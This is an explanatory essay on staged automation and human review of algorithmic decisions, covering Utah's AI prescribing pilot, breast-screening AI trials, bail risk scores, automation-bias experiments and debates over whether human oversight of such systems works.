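Small stages are much better at exposing common errors than rare ones. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) describes a system that California's employment department bought during the pandemic to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The system led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of them legitimate. If half of a system's flags are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a one in a million chance of containing no errors, so a morning spent checking flagged claims would have given the department enough evidence to stop using it.

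### When later cases are different

The rule of three is valid only if later cases resemble the ones already checked. The first people to try a prescribing app may be younger or healthier than those who come later, or better at describing their symptoms. Finding no errors among them doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate for an 80-year-old taking nine medicines. Counting each group of medications separately helps, but each count still mixes patients of different ages and illnesses.

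The rule also assumes that the system stays the same and that reviewers notice its errors. A company that changes its software after 250 cases should arguably restart the count, at least for the decisions the change affects. Reviewers who work from the system's notes can't notice relevant information it failed to collect, and a review the next day is too early to catch a side effect that takes a month to develop.

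### Deciding more than once

Srinivasan and Laird wrote their guide for public agencies on behalf of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil rights organisation. It starts before any pilot does, and has four steps:

1. Identify an important problem, measure how bad it is now and set a target.
2. List possible solutions, including ones without AI. An agency worried about fraud might use simple rules, for example, or improve its identity checks.
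3. Assess the AI option on four criteria: evidence that it works for this purpose, the quality of the data, the agency's readiness to run and monitor it, and the results of risk assessments. Then compare it with the alternatives.
4. Publish the reasoning.

Each criterion in the guide comes with red flags that should halt the work, at least until the agency has done more research. One is a lack of evidence that AI would do better than the alternatives. Another is a vendor's refusal to answer questions, even if the vendor says the answers are trade secrets.

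The agency repeats the third step after testing and again once the system is running. Each time, it can proceed "for now", return to an earlier stage or stop. After deployment, stopping means rolling the system back. The guide warns agencies not to keep a system just because they have spent money on it. It leaves them to write their own criteria for stopping, so an agency could follow every step without setting a numerical threshold for stopping.

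The guide's advice on what to avoid is less convincing. It calls AI inherently ineffective at predicting social outcomes such as reoffending. Such predictions are often poor, but in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, people seldom did better than a formula. By the guide's own method, the agency should compare the system's predictions with those of whoever makes them now.

Some health bodies also give conditional approvals. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out early value assessments, which can let the health service use a promising technology while gathering evidence on questions NICE has listed. In 2025 NICE allowed this for DERM, software that assesses images of suspicious skin lesions. In 2023 it asked for more research before hospitals adopted software that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. A regulator can therefore let some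 systems into use while evidence is still being gathered and hold others back.

### A way back to full review

Critics object that staged automation tends to move only towards less review. Doctronic's agreement, for example, lists no result that would send the system from phase 2 back to phase 1, although the office can demand a plan to fix a problem and either side can end the pilot at any time. Reviewers cost money, so the company always has a reason to want the next phase.

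In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live, and objected that the system would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every refill. That was a good answer about phase 1, but the board was worried about what would happen once those reviews stopped. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

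Under the state's terms for the acne pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. This covers sudden failures better than gradual ones, because a slow rise in unsuitable prescriptions might never injure anyone badly enough to count as a severe adverse event. The state's FAQ gives the agreement rate a pilot needs to leave the first stage, but no rate below which it must return.

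Such a rule isn't hard to write. Suppose physicians check 100 randomly chosen prescriptions a month, and full review resumes if they find two or more serious errors. A system with a true serious error rate of 3% would trigger full review in about 80% of months. One with a rate of 0.3% would trigger it by chance in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. An institution could pick other numbers, but it should do so before the results come in, when nobody yet knows whose product will go back to full review.

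Defenders can point out that Utah has already tightened the pilot once, by requiring separate counts and removing two drugs, and that Doctronic was still in phase 1 after five months. Their best reply is that the waiver lapses, and the old rule applies again, unless the state decides to extend the pilot. It may do so twice, by up to 12 months each time.

### The people who go first

The other main objection is that the first patients bear the risk of an experiment. In Utah, though, patients in the first stage are the best protected, because a physician approves their prescriptions. The risk begins in the second stage, when patients get the medicine before anyone has checked the decision.

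Defenders reply that these patients agree to take part and can ask for a physician at any point. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical or medical harm. Waiting can also harm patients. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and people who run out of blood pressure tablets may go without.

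That reply is weaker in courts and benefits offices, where people usually can't choose a human decision-maker instead. An agency can reduce the risk by adding an earlier stage, in which the system processes live cases but caseworkers still make every decision without seeing its answers. The agency then compares the two sets of decisions, and where they differ, somebody senior has to work out which was right. This takes staff time and saves none at first, but no claimant loses money to an untested system while the agency learns how often it errs.

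## Whether a person and a machine together decide better than either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, a machine alone and the two together. On average, people with a machine did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the machine. This shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

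That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the machine, the pair did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the machine was better, the pair did worse than the machine alone by 0.54. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the pair 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

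Since these experiments, machines have overtaken people on many more tasks, so the result for tasks where the machine is better probably applies more widely than it did in 2023. In the projection from the fact-checking experiment, the strong 2026 model also did better alone than people who saw its assessments. But a hospital can't use the average to predict its own result, because the average depends on which tasks researchers happened to choose.

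### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding a person lowers accuracy only because people use the machine's answer imperfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss to how people combine the machine's evidence with their own.

In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a program each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among a million people, each would flag 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy, so a flag from either alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the doctor and the program use independent evidence, they will both flag about 490 ill people and 100 healthy ones, so a flag from both means an 83.1% chance.

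Now suppose that the doctor and the program are both reacting to the same shadow on the X-ray. The second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who takes the program's agreement as confirmation will put it at 83%. Treating pieces of evidence as independent when they partly share a source is called *correlation neglect*. The *overlap* is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has.

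Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when the mistake matters. In their model, the person has an amount of evidence $\tau_H$ and the machine an amount $\tau_A$. Anyone with evidence $\tau$ is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person who weighed everything correctly would always do at least as well as the better of the two, and strictly better unless the machine's evidence already contained all of hers. A person who ignores the overlap $\lambda$ adds the two bodies of evidence together as if they were separate. The machine alone then beats her once

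$$\frac{\tau_A}{\tau_H}>\frac{1+\sqrt{1+8\lambda}}{4\lambda}$$

Take a person who is right 76% of the time alone, and a machine that shares half of its evidence with her. The model gives these accuracies:

| Machine alone | Person with machine, counting shared evidence twice | Person with machine, weighing it correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 69.1% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| 76.0% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| 81.6% | 81.6% | 82.0% |
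| 84.1% | 82.9% | 84.1% |

When the machine's accuracy is below about 82%, she decides more accurately with it than either would alone, even though she misuses it. Above that, her decisions with the machine are less accurate than the machine's alone. In the last row, the machine already uses all her evidence, so she can only reduce accuracy by counting that evidence again.

When the overlap is large, a weak machine can also make the person less accurate than she was alone. At 90% overlap, any machine that is right less than about 74% of the time would do this. Amin and colleagues conclude that the machine alone must eventually do better than the two together if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using them. This assumes the overlap stays the same. A hospital could reduce it by having the doctor examine the patient instead of rereading the image, and both papers recommend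 training machines to supply what people miss.

The main assumption behind dividing cases by confidence is that people's accuracy depends only on the machine's stated probability. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption typically fails when the person and the machine share evidence.

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, saw the response of one of two 2024 language models, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers who saw responses from the stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. Workers who saw responses from the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b, scored about the same as that model alone.

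So the machine alone did do better at the higher level of ability, but mostly because the workers distrusted it, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap mattered less, since it was small (about 7% for GPT-4o) and the data ruled out complete neglect of it. When the workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they went with its answer 70% of the time. A rule that chose its answer in 92% of those cases would have raised their accuracy by 2.6 points, nearly to GPT-4o's own.

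In the model, distrust this strong is enough by itself to make a person with a machine's advice less accurate than the machine alone. For a person who is right 76% of the time unaided, this would happen with any machine that was right more than about 86% of the time, even if the two shared no evidence. An institution would need to know whether its staff distrust the machine or double-count shared evidence before it tried to correct them, because telling people to trust a weak machine more makes double-counting worse.

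### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine's largest tests of people working with machines come from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

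The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1–9 and two read each scan that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. This meant that no woman got her result from software alone.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
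| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures are from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, which also reports a 44.2% fall in radiologists' reading workload. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that around 90% of scans went to a single reader. The average scan therefore needed about 1.1 readings instead of two, so the design implies a similar fall of about 45%.

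*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI support and 93 without. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI support would pass if the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, and it passed narrowly. The trial doesn't establish that AI support lowers the rate.

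Screening with AI support found about 75 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Some may have been growths that would never have harmed the woman, so treating them would not help her.

MASAI compared one way of combining radiologists and AI with reading by two radiologists. That is the right comparison for a programme short of radiologists, and AI support looks clearly better in it. But no group had a single radiologist without AI, and none had AI without a radiologist, so the trial can't show whether the two together do better than either alone. A study in Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, comes closer to testing whether a radiologist with AI does better than a radiologist alone. According to the same systematic review, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women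 with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in how many women they recalled.

### England's trial of AI in place of a reader

England began recruiting for an even larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three arms, which each of about 30 screening centres will run on different clinic days, chosen at random:

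- Two experts read each scan, as now.
- One expert reads it, and AI then takes the place of the second reader, looking for cancers the expert missed.
- AI scores the scan before anyone reads it. One expert reads low-risk scans and two read high-risk ones, and all of them know the AI's assessment.

If the readers disagree about recalling a woman, a third expert or a panel decides. In the AI-first arm, scans with a very high score always go to the third expert or panel. At least one person reads every scan in all three arms.

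In the arm where AI comes second, the expert reads the scan before the software is used, so her reading is independent evidence. In the arm where AI comes first, she already knows the software's score and may count it twice by treating her agreement with it as confirmation. The trial won't isolate this effect, because the arms also differ in how many people read each scan, but a large difference in their results would be a reason to study it.

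An AI arm counts as more effective only if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading does and leads to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The researchers will analyse these outcomes before they know the interval cancer rates, which take about three more years to collect. England could therefore have a favourable result before anyone knows how many cancers the new arrangements missed. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

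### Scans that only software reads

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to testing AI by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, while the AI served as an independent third reader. With three separate opinions on every woman, the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

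One radiologist plus AI would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone would have found 2% fewer, so adding a radiologist to the AI would have increased the number of cancers found by about 6%. The systematic review counts both as no worse than the usual practice, within the study's margin. The pair did better than would be expected from the meta-analysis, perhaps because neither reader saw the other's answer and either could send a scan for discussion.

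"AI alone" is not quite accurate, because radiologists met to discuss the scans that the AI flagged and decided which women to recall. The figure describes software that is allowed to clear women but not recall them, much like a benefits system that is allowed to pay claims but not refuse them. It was also calculated from scans that two radiologists had in fact read.

How many cancers a programme would miss by letting software clear women depends on where it sets the threshold. When researchers ran MASAI's version of the software on past Norwegian scans, 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10. The rest, about one in eight, scored 9 or below. If Swedish women are similar, removing the one radiologist who read each of MASAI's low-scoring scans could have meant missing a substantial number of cancers. With a newer version of the software, 93.5% scored 10.

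A programme could instead let software clear only the least suspicious scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 past Norwegian scans in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70%. Dropping one of two readers saves at most half the reading, so a 70% cut means most scans would have had no human reader. The software would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In a programme that screens 100,000 women and finds 600 cancers, that would be about 16 women.

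Whether 16 is too many depends partly on what the radiologists would do with the time. If they used it to find more than 16 cancers elsewhere, the programme would detect more overall. A study of old scans can't show whether they would.

### Risk scores in Dane County

Screening programmes eventually learn about most of their misses, because the women develop symptoms. Courts have no equivalent for the people they detain.

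Kosuke Imai and his co-authors ran a study in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment scores an arrested person's risk from their age and criminal record, and comes with a recommendation to require cash bail or to release them on a signed promise to return. In 2023 the researchers reported that showing it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

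*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025), a further analysis of 1,891 cases, measured how accurate the judges' decisions were. It counted a decision as a mistake if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or released someone who then got into trouble. Giving judges the assessment didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The assessment alone generally did worse than judges with or without it, and so did a large language model.

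Random assignment allows a fair comparison of judges with and without the assessment, even though nobody can observe how the defendants on whom they imposed bail would have behaved if released. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Judges without the assessment release 700, of whom 560 stay out of trouble. Judges with it release 720, of whom 580 stay out of trouble. We don't know how many would have stayed out of trouble if everyone had been released, but the number should be about the same in both groups because they were formed at random. Judges with the assessment must therefore have imposed bail needlessly on about 20 fewer people.

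This doesn't work for the assessment alone, because it never decided cases without a judge. If it recommends releasing 100 people on whom judges imposed bail, it could be wrong about anywhere from none to all of them. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for its accuracy.

The result counts against replacing those judges with that tool, but it's weak evidence about machines in general. The tool is a simple tally, and its recommendations depend on someone's choice of how much risk justifies cash bail. A different cut-off might have produced better recommendations from the same scores.

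### Judges who depart from the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to dramatic events.

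They had no randomised trial to draw on, so they relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less by chance, and that some judges release more people than others. To simplify, suppose that 14% of those released get into trouble when judges release 70% of defendants, 16% when they release 80%, and 18% when they release 90%. Extending the line suggests that the figure would be 20% if judges released everyone.

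If 200 of 1,000 defendants would get into trouble on release, a judge who releases 800 and sees 128 of them get into trouble must have detained about 72 of the people who would have. Detaining 200 people at random would have caught 40, so she is doing better than chance. An algorithm that detained 200 people and caught 90 would be doing better than she is. The method assumes that the trend across judges continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient one, which nobody can check.

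This comparison also holds the number of people detained constant, whereas the Dane County study used the tool's recommendations as written. This may partly explain why judges look better there, because a tool can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of Kentucky, raises doubts about whether an override is always a mistake. The state made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but drifted back towards their old habits over the next few years. Releases rose only slightly, and missed hearings and offences before trial did not fall. Stevenson compared the whole caseload before and after the law, so she didn't need to guess what any one detained person would have done. But anything else that changed in Kentucky at the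 time could have affected the totals.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac then studied sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend and so get higher scores.

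Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who follows that practice is pursuing an aim that the score leaves out, even though her leniency is an error when measured by reoffending. Replacing her with the score would change the aim of the decision as well as its accuracy. Bail is a narrower decision than sentencing, so this defence covers fewer of the overrides that Angelova and her co-authors studied.

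### Testing the machine without the person

To learn whether the person adds anything, an institution has to know what the machine would have decided alone and whether it would have been right. A screening programme can find out most of this from stored scans and a few years of follow-up. But it can't learn that way how radiologists would read the scans left to them after software had cleared the others, or how many women would stop coming for screening.

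In bail, outcomes are missing for the people who matter most to the comparison, those whom the machine would release but the judge has detained. A court could learn how they behave after release by freeing a few at random. That would be hard to defend to a victim of someone freed this way, but in principle no harder than detaining people on a guess that nobody checks.

Benefits offices can most easily compare people, software and the two together, because they can usually check a claim whether they approved or refused it. An office could randomly assign claims to caseworkers alone, software alone or caseworkers with software, and investigate every claim in the sample before any refusal took effect. If the true accuracy of two groups were 93% and 95%, the office would need about 2,200 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

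## Whether reviewers still catch the errors of a system that is usually right

When a benefits office lets software pay claims but not refuse them, the 28,500 eligible people the software would turn away depend on a caseworker to notice its mistakes. Her overall accuracy doesn't show how often she does, because if she corrects 15 of the software's errors and overturns 15 of its correct answers, she scores the same as a colleague who accepts every answer unread. To count how many errors people catch, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so they usually make the software give some wrong answers on purpose.

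### Complacency in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

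Some of those people became complacent with an automated routine that was consistently poor, so complacency can occur even when a machine performs badly. Consistent behaviour seems to be enough to cause it.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the routine's misses very efficiently, however reliable it was. This suggests that much of the danger for a caseworker comes from having other work to do. But each session lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch for a rare event, and a caseworker reviews files all day.

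### Recruiters with good and bad advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better machine makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants to interview for a software job, based only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international numeracy test, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter assessed 44 résumés, the first 12 for practice, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. One group worked alone. The others saw recommendations from a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which kind they had.

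Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* gives the usual reading, which is that recruiters with high-quality AI grew lazy and decided worse than those with low-quality AI or none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the accuracy rates from the paper's regressions and disagreed. The same method gives the rest of this table:

| Recruiters' help | Right decisions | Tool alone | Time per résumé |
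| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| Weaker tool | 75.4% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Better tool | 74.4% | 85% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect tool | 84.8% | 100% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better tool did no worse than those with none. They were one point behind recruiters with the weaker tool, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer, though still borderline (p ≈ 0.05), on a second measure that accounted for how confident recruiters were in each decision. There is much stronger evidence that recruiters with the weaker tool took longer. But those with the better tool took about as long as those with no tool, so the weaker tool may have made recruiters more attentive, rather than the better tool making them less so.

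Collins mainly objects that the recruiters lowered accuracy to 74%, when the better tool alone would have been right 85% of the time. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

The paper also reports how often recruiters followed the tool, and from that one can work out roughly what happened to its mistakes. Recruiters rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations from the better tool. To finish at 74%, they must have fixed about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 of its correct answers. They rejected 47 in 100 from the weaker tool, fixing about 24 of its 25 errors and overturning about 23 correct answers. So people with the better tool do seem to have missed more of its errors, as Dell'Acqua argues, and they would still have done better to interfere less. (Catching 24 errors out of 25 looks too good for people who were right 72% of the time unaided, so these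 figures are only a rough guide.)

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The recruiters read in their instructions that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". They may have reacted to this wording rather than to the percentages. If so, an office could keep its staff alert by describing a good tool less favourably.

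### Wrong advice to doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had chosen the ratings themselves, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

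| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are large, but they are measured against performance with good advice rather than no advice, so they include the loss of whatever help the good advice gave. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem, because nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Expertise seems to have protected the last group completely on this task,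 although 30 readings per group is a small number.

Doctors also follow bad advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

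The real effect on a case with bad advice is probably larger. If the doctors did equally well on the three sound cases, they must have lost about 28 points on each of the other three. And according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

None of these experiments used a system that was right 99% of the time. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases, because researchers need many errors to measure anything in a short experiment. People who see an error once a month may well be less alert than these doctors were. But doctors may also be more careful with real patients than with fictitious cases.

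Warning reviewers that a system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after such a warning. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In the best-known case of staff resisting a faulty machine, they may have done so because its answers were easier to check.

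### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

When somebody in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, phones to report a child at risk, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 that uses government records to estimate the risk to the child. If the part of the score that predicts removal from home reached 18, the screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

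Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some of the software's inputs were wrong. For example, database queries returned zeros for families that did have a history. As a result, screeners saw some scores that were too low or otherwise wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required approval. They hadn't simply ignored the tool, because their decisions had changed markedly after it was introduced.

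The screeners had information that the software lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* stresses this second point, because the county's data systems still held the correct history when the software miscounted it. Even without suspecting a fault, a screener who read the file would find a family with three earlier investigations worrying, whatever its score.

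This is good evidence from real decisions about children's safety, but it has limits. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off. "Wrong" here means only that a score differed from the one the tool should have displayed, and even that intended score could be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors mention a similar accident in Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

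*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers weaker reassurance from a trial in real clinics. The researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, and could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. But doctors who copy nothing may still miss errors, and the researchers planted none to test this. Agarwal and colleagues report that people in the fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the machine was confident, but still gave its assessments too little weight.

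De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed that people tend to trust machines too much in some kinds of work and too little in others. When machines help with diagnosis, where somebody could check the answer, researchers have mostly found too much trust. They have mostly found distrust when machines predict what people will do, where even a good forecast is often wrong and users see it fail. A hospital may therefore need to make its radiologists more sceptical, while a court may need its judges to override the machine less often.

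### What an override rate can reveal

Outside experiments, the figure that institutions usually have is how often staff depart from the system. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again, and police use the result to decide how much protection she gets. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audited the system from outside, reported that officers kept its automatic rating in 95% of cases. They could raise the rating but not lower it. (Spain brought in a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025.)

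A rate of 95% sounds like rubber-stamping, and it may have been. But officers who agreed with a system that was right 95% of the time could have been doing their job perfectly. Take 10,000 cases, with 500 errors by the system, and two offices that each override it 500 times:

| | Careful office | Office that overrides at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System's errors corrected | 500 | 25 |
| Correct results overturned | 0 | 475 |
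| Wrong results at the end | 0 | 950 |

The two have the same override rate, and in the second office people do almost twice as badly as the system alone. In general, if the system errs with probability *p*, reviewers catch a share *d* of its errors, and they wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct answers, then

$$\text{override rate}=pd+(1-p)f$$

An institution can't work out *d* from the override rate alone. For VioGén, it would also struggle to work out *p*, because a woman who wasn't attacked may have been safe all along, or the police may have protected her.

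The time reviewers spend on each case is a better sign of whether they are checking it than how often they agree with the system. Doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which shows that they weren't reading the files.

Demanding more overrides would be the wrong response. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases and staff have to override it in 5% of cases, they will overturn at least 49 correct answers for each error they fix. Yet some official guidance comes close to demanding more overrides, because it treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Ben Green sees this guidance as an example of what is wrong with oversight policies in general.

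### Ben Green's objection, and a reply

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sorted 41 laws and official documents into three approaches. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that staff be free to depart from the machine's advice, and a third group requires "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

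Green relied partly on evidence from courts and police forces. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release people, which kept more defendants in jail, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Green also argued that the usual remedies work poorly. For example, automation bias persists after training, and explaining a machine's answer can make people trust the answer more even when it is wrong.

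Green argues that human oversight that doesn't work is worse than none. An agency can adopt a poor system because a person will be checking it, and then blame that person, who has little power, when something goes wrong. He thinks officials who would trust a system only with frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using it.

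Even if nearly all of this evidence is accepted, reviewers can be useful without being reliable. If a system makes 30,000 errors in a million cases and reviewers catch only a fifth of them, 6,000 people get the right answer who otherwise wouldn't. If reviewers also overturn 0.5% of the correct answers, they create 4,850 new errors, which still leaves 1,150 fewer errors overall. In Allegheny County, which Green acknowledges as an exception, staff could check a score against the records. An agency could get closer to those conditions by letting staff override the system only when they can point to a fact in the file.

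The margin is thin, however. If reviewers overturned 1% of the correct answers instead of 0.5%, they would create 9,700 new errors and do more harm than good. Nobody can know whether review helps or harms in a given office without measuring it. So the reply justifies oversight in some offices, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence before an agency relies on it. He separately requires public approval for every system, and an agency could reasonably worry about the delay.

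### What it costs to keep somebody checking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School ask whether looking for errors is worth a reviewer's effort in the first place. Every check takes time and effort, and if the machine is nearly always right, she will nearly always find nothing to correct.

Suppose a check costs her *c*, the machine errs with probability *p*, and a check catches a share *d* of errors. Her employer can't see whether she checked, so it pays her a reward *R* whenever the final result is right. If she signs without looking, the result is right with probability 1 − *p*. If she checks, that rises to 1 − *p* + *pd*. Checking therefore earns her an extra *Rpd* on average, and she will do it only if

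$$R\ \ge\ \frac{c}{pd}$$

Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 90% of errors. The last column shows how much the check is worth to the institution if each error does $5,000 of damage.

| Machine's error rate | Reward needed per correct result | Value of one check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $11 | $450 |
| 1% | $111 | $45 |
| 0.1% | $1,111 | $4.50 |

Even in the last row, a check is worth more than the dollar it costs, so everyone would gain if the reviewer did it. But to get her to check, the institution would have to pay $1,111 on almost every file to save $4.50. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative calls this the human-AI contracting paradox and lists three rational responses. An organisation can delay adopting the better system, rely on the machine alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable machine that keeps people engaged.

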